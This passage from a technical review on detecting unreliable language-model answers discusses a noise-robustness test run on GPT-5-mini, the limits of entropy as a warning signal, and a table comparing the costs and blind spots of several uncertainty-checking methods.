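They applied the test to GPT-5-mini. In text, the noise consisted of dropped words, swapped letters, keyboard errors, and random insertions and deletions. Accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, three of reviews and one of financial news. When they added random noise to the columns of numerical tables, performance fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. In 17 of the 49, it fell significantly under only one of the two kinds of noise tested. With two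 tests per task, chance alone could produce significant drops in as many as 13 of the 138 tasks, so the number of real drops may be lower than 49.

A judge can fail the test without ignoring its input. The noise may leave the important information intact, or the judge may rely on a column of categories that the noise does not change. A judge that is already guessing would fail whether or not it read the table, because noise cannot lower its accuracy. The follow-up evidence is also weak. On clean data, median accuracy was 0.618 on tasks without a response and 0.691 on tasks with one, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.036 to 0.186, includes zero.

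Passing the test also says little about confidence, because the test measures accuracy. All four text datasets passed, but a judge whose accuracy falls steadily could still be certain of every wrong label. Researchers could fit the same line to entropy, which should rise with noise if it is to serve as a warning. This would need no labels and would check whether entropy responds to a particular kind of damage before anyone relies on it. Even then, a clear trend over a whole dataset would not guarantee a warning on each prompt, as Muhamath's masked images showed.

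### What each method costs and misses

Comparing adapters takes the most computation. A multiple-choice question needs five passes instead of one. For short open-ended answers, Manchingal and colleagues' system took 68 to 89 steps per question on CoQA and on TriviaQA without passages, with five passes at each step. Each question took 12 to 24 seconds, including the comparison of meanings, while semantic entropy with 16 samples took two or three seconds. Training takes about one GPU-hour per adapter.

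| Method | Extra computation | Access needed | Failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing adapters | Five times the passes, plus a search for open-ended answers | Model weights and training data for the task | A wrong guess that all the adapters share |
| Comparing models | At least one answer from each extra model | Text only | A wrong guess that all the models share |
| Sampling paraphrases | 6 or 12 answers in the experiments, plus writing the paraphrases | Text only | A gap or falsehood that survives rewording |
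| Entropy as a flip predictor | None | Token probabilities | A wrong answer that stays the same, or a flip despite low entropy |
| Noise-response test | Five runs of a labelled set per noise level | Text and labelled examples | A confident error on an individual prompt |

Calculating entropy first, and running checks that need more computation only when it is high, is a sensible way to handle answers that might change if the prompt were reworded. But when a model fills in a damaged prompt with one strong guess, its entropy is low, so the answer would not be checked further. To catch such errors, a system has to run the second check on at least some low-entropy answers, particularly where a wrong one would do the most harm.
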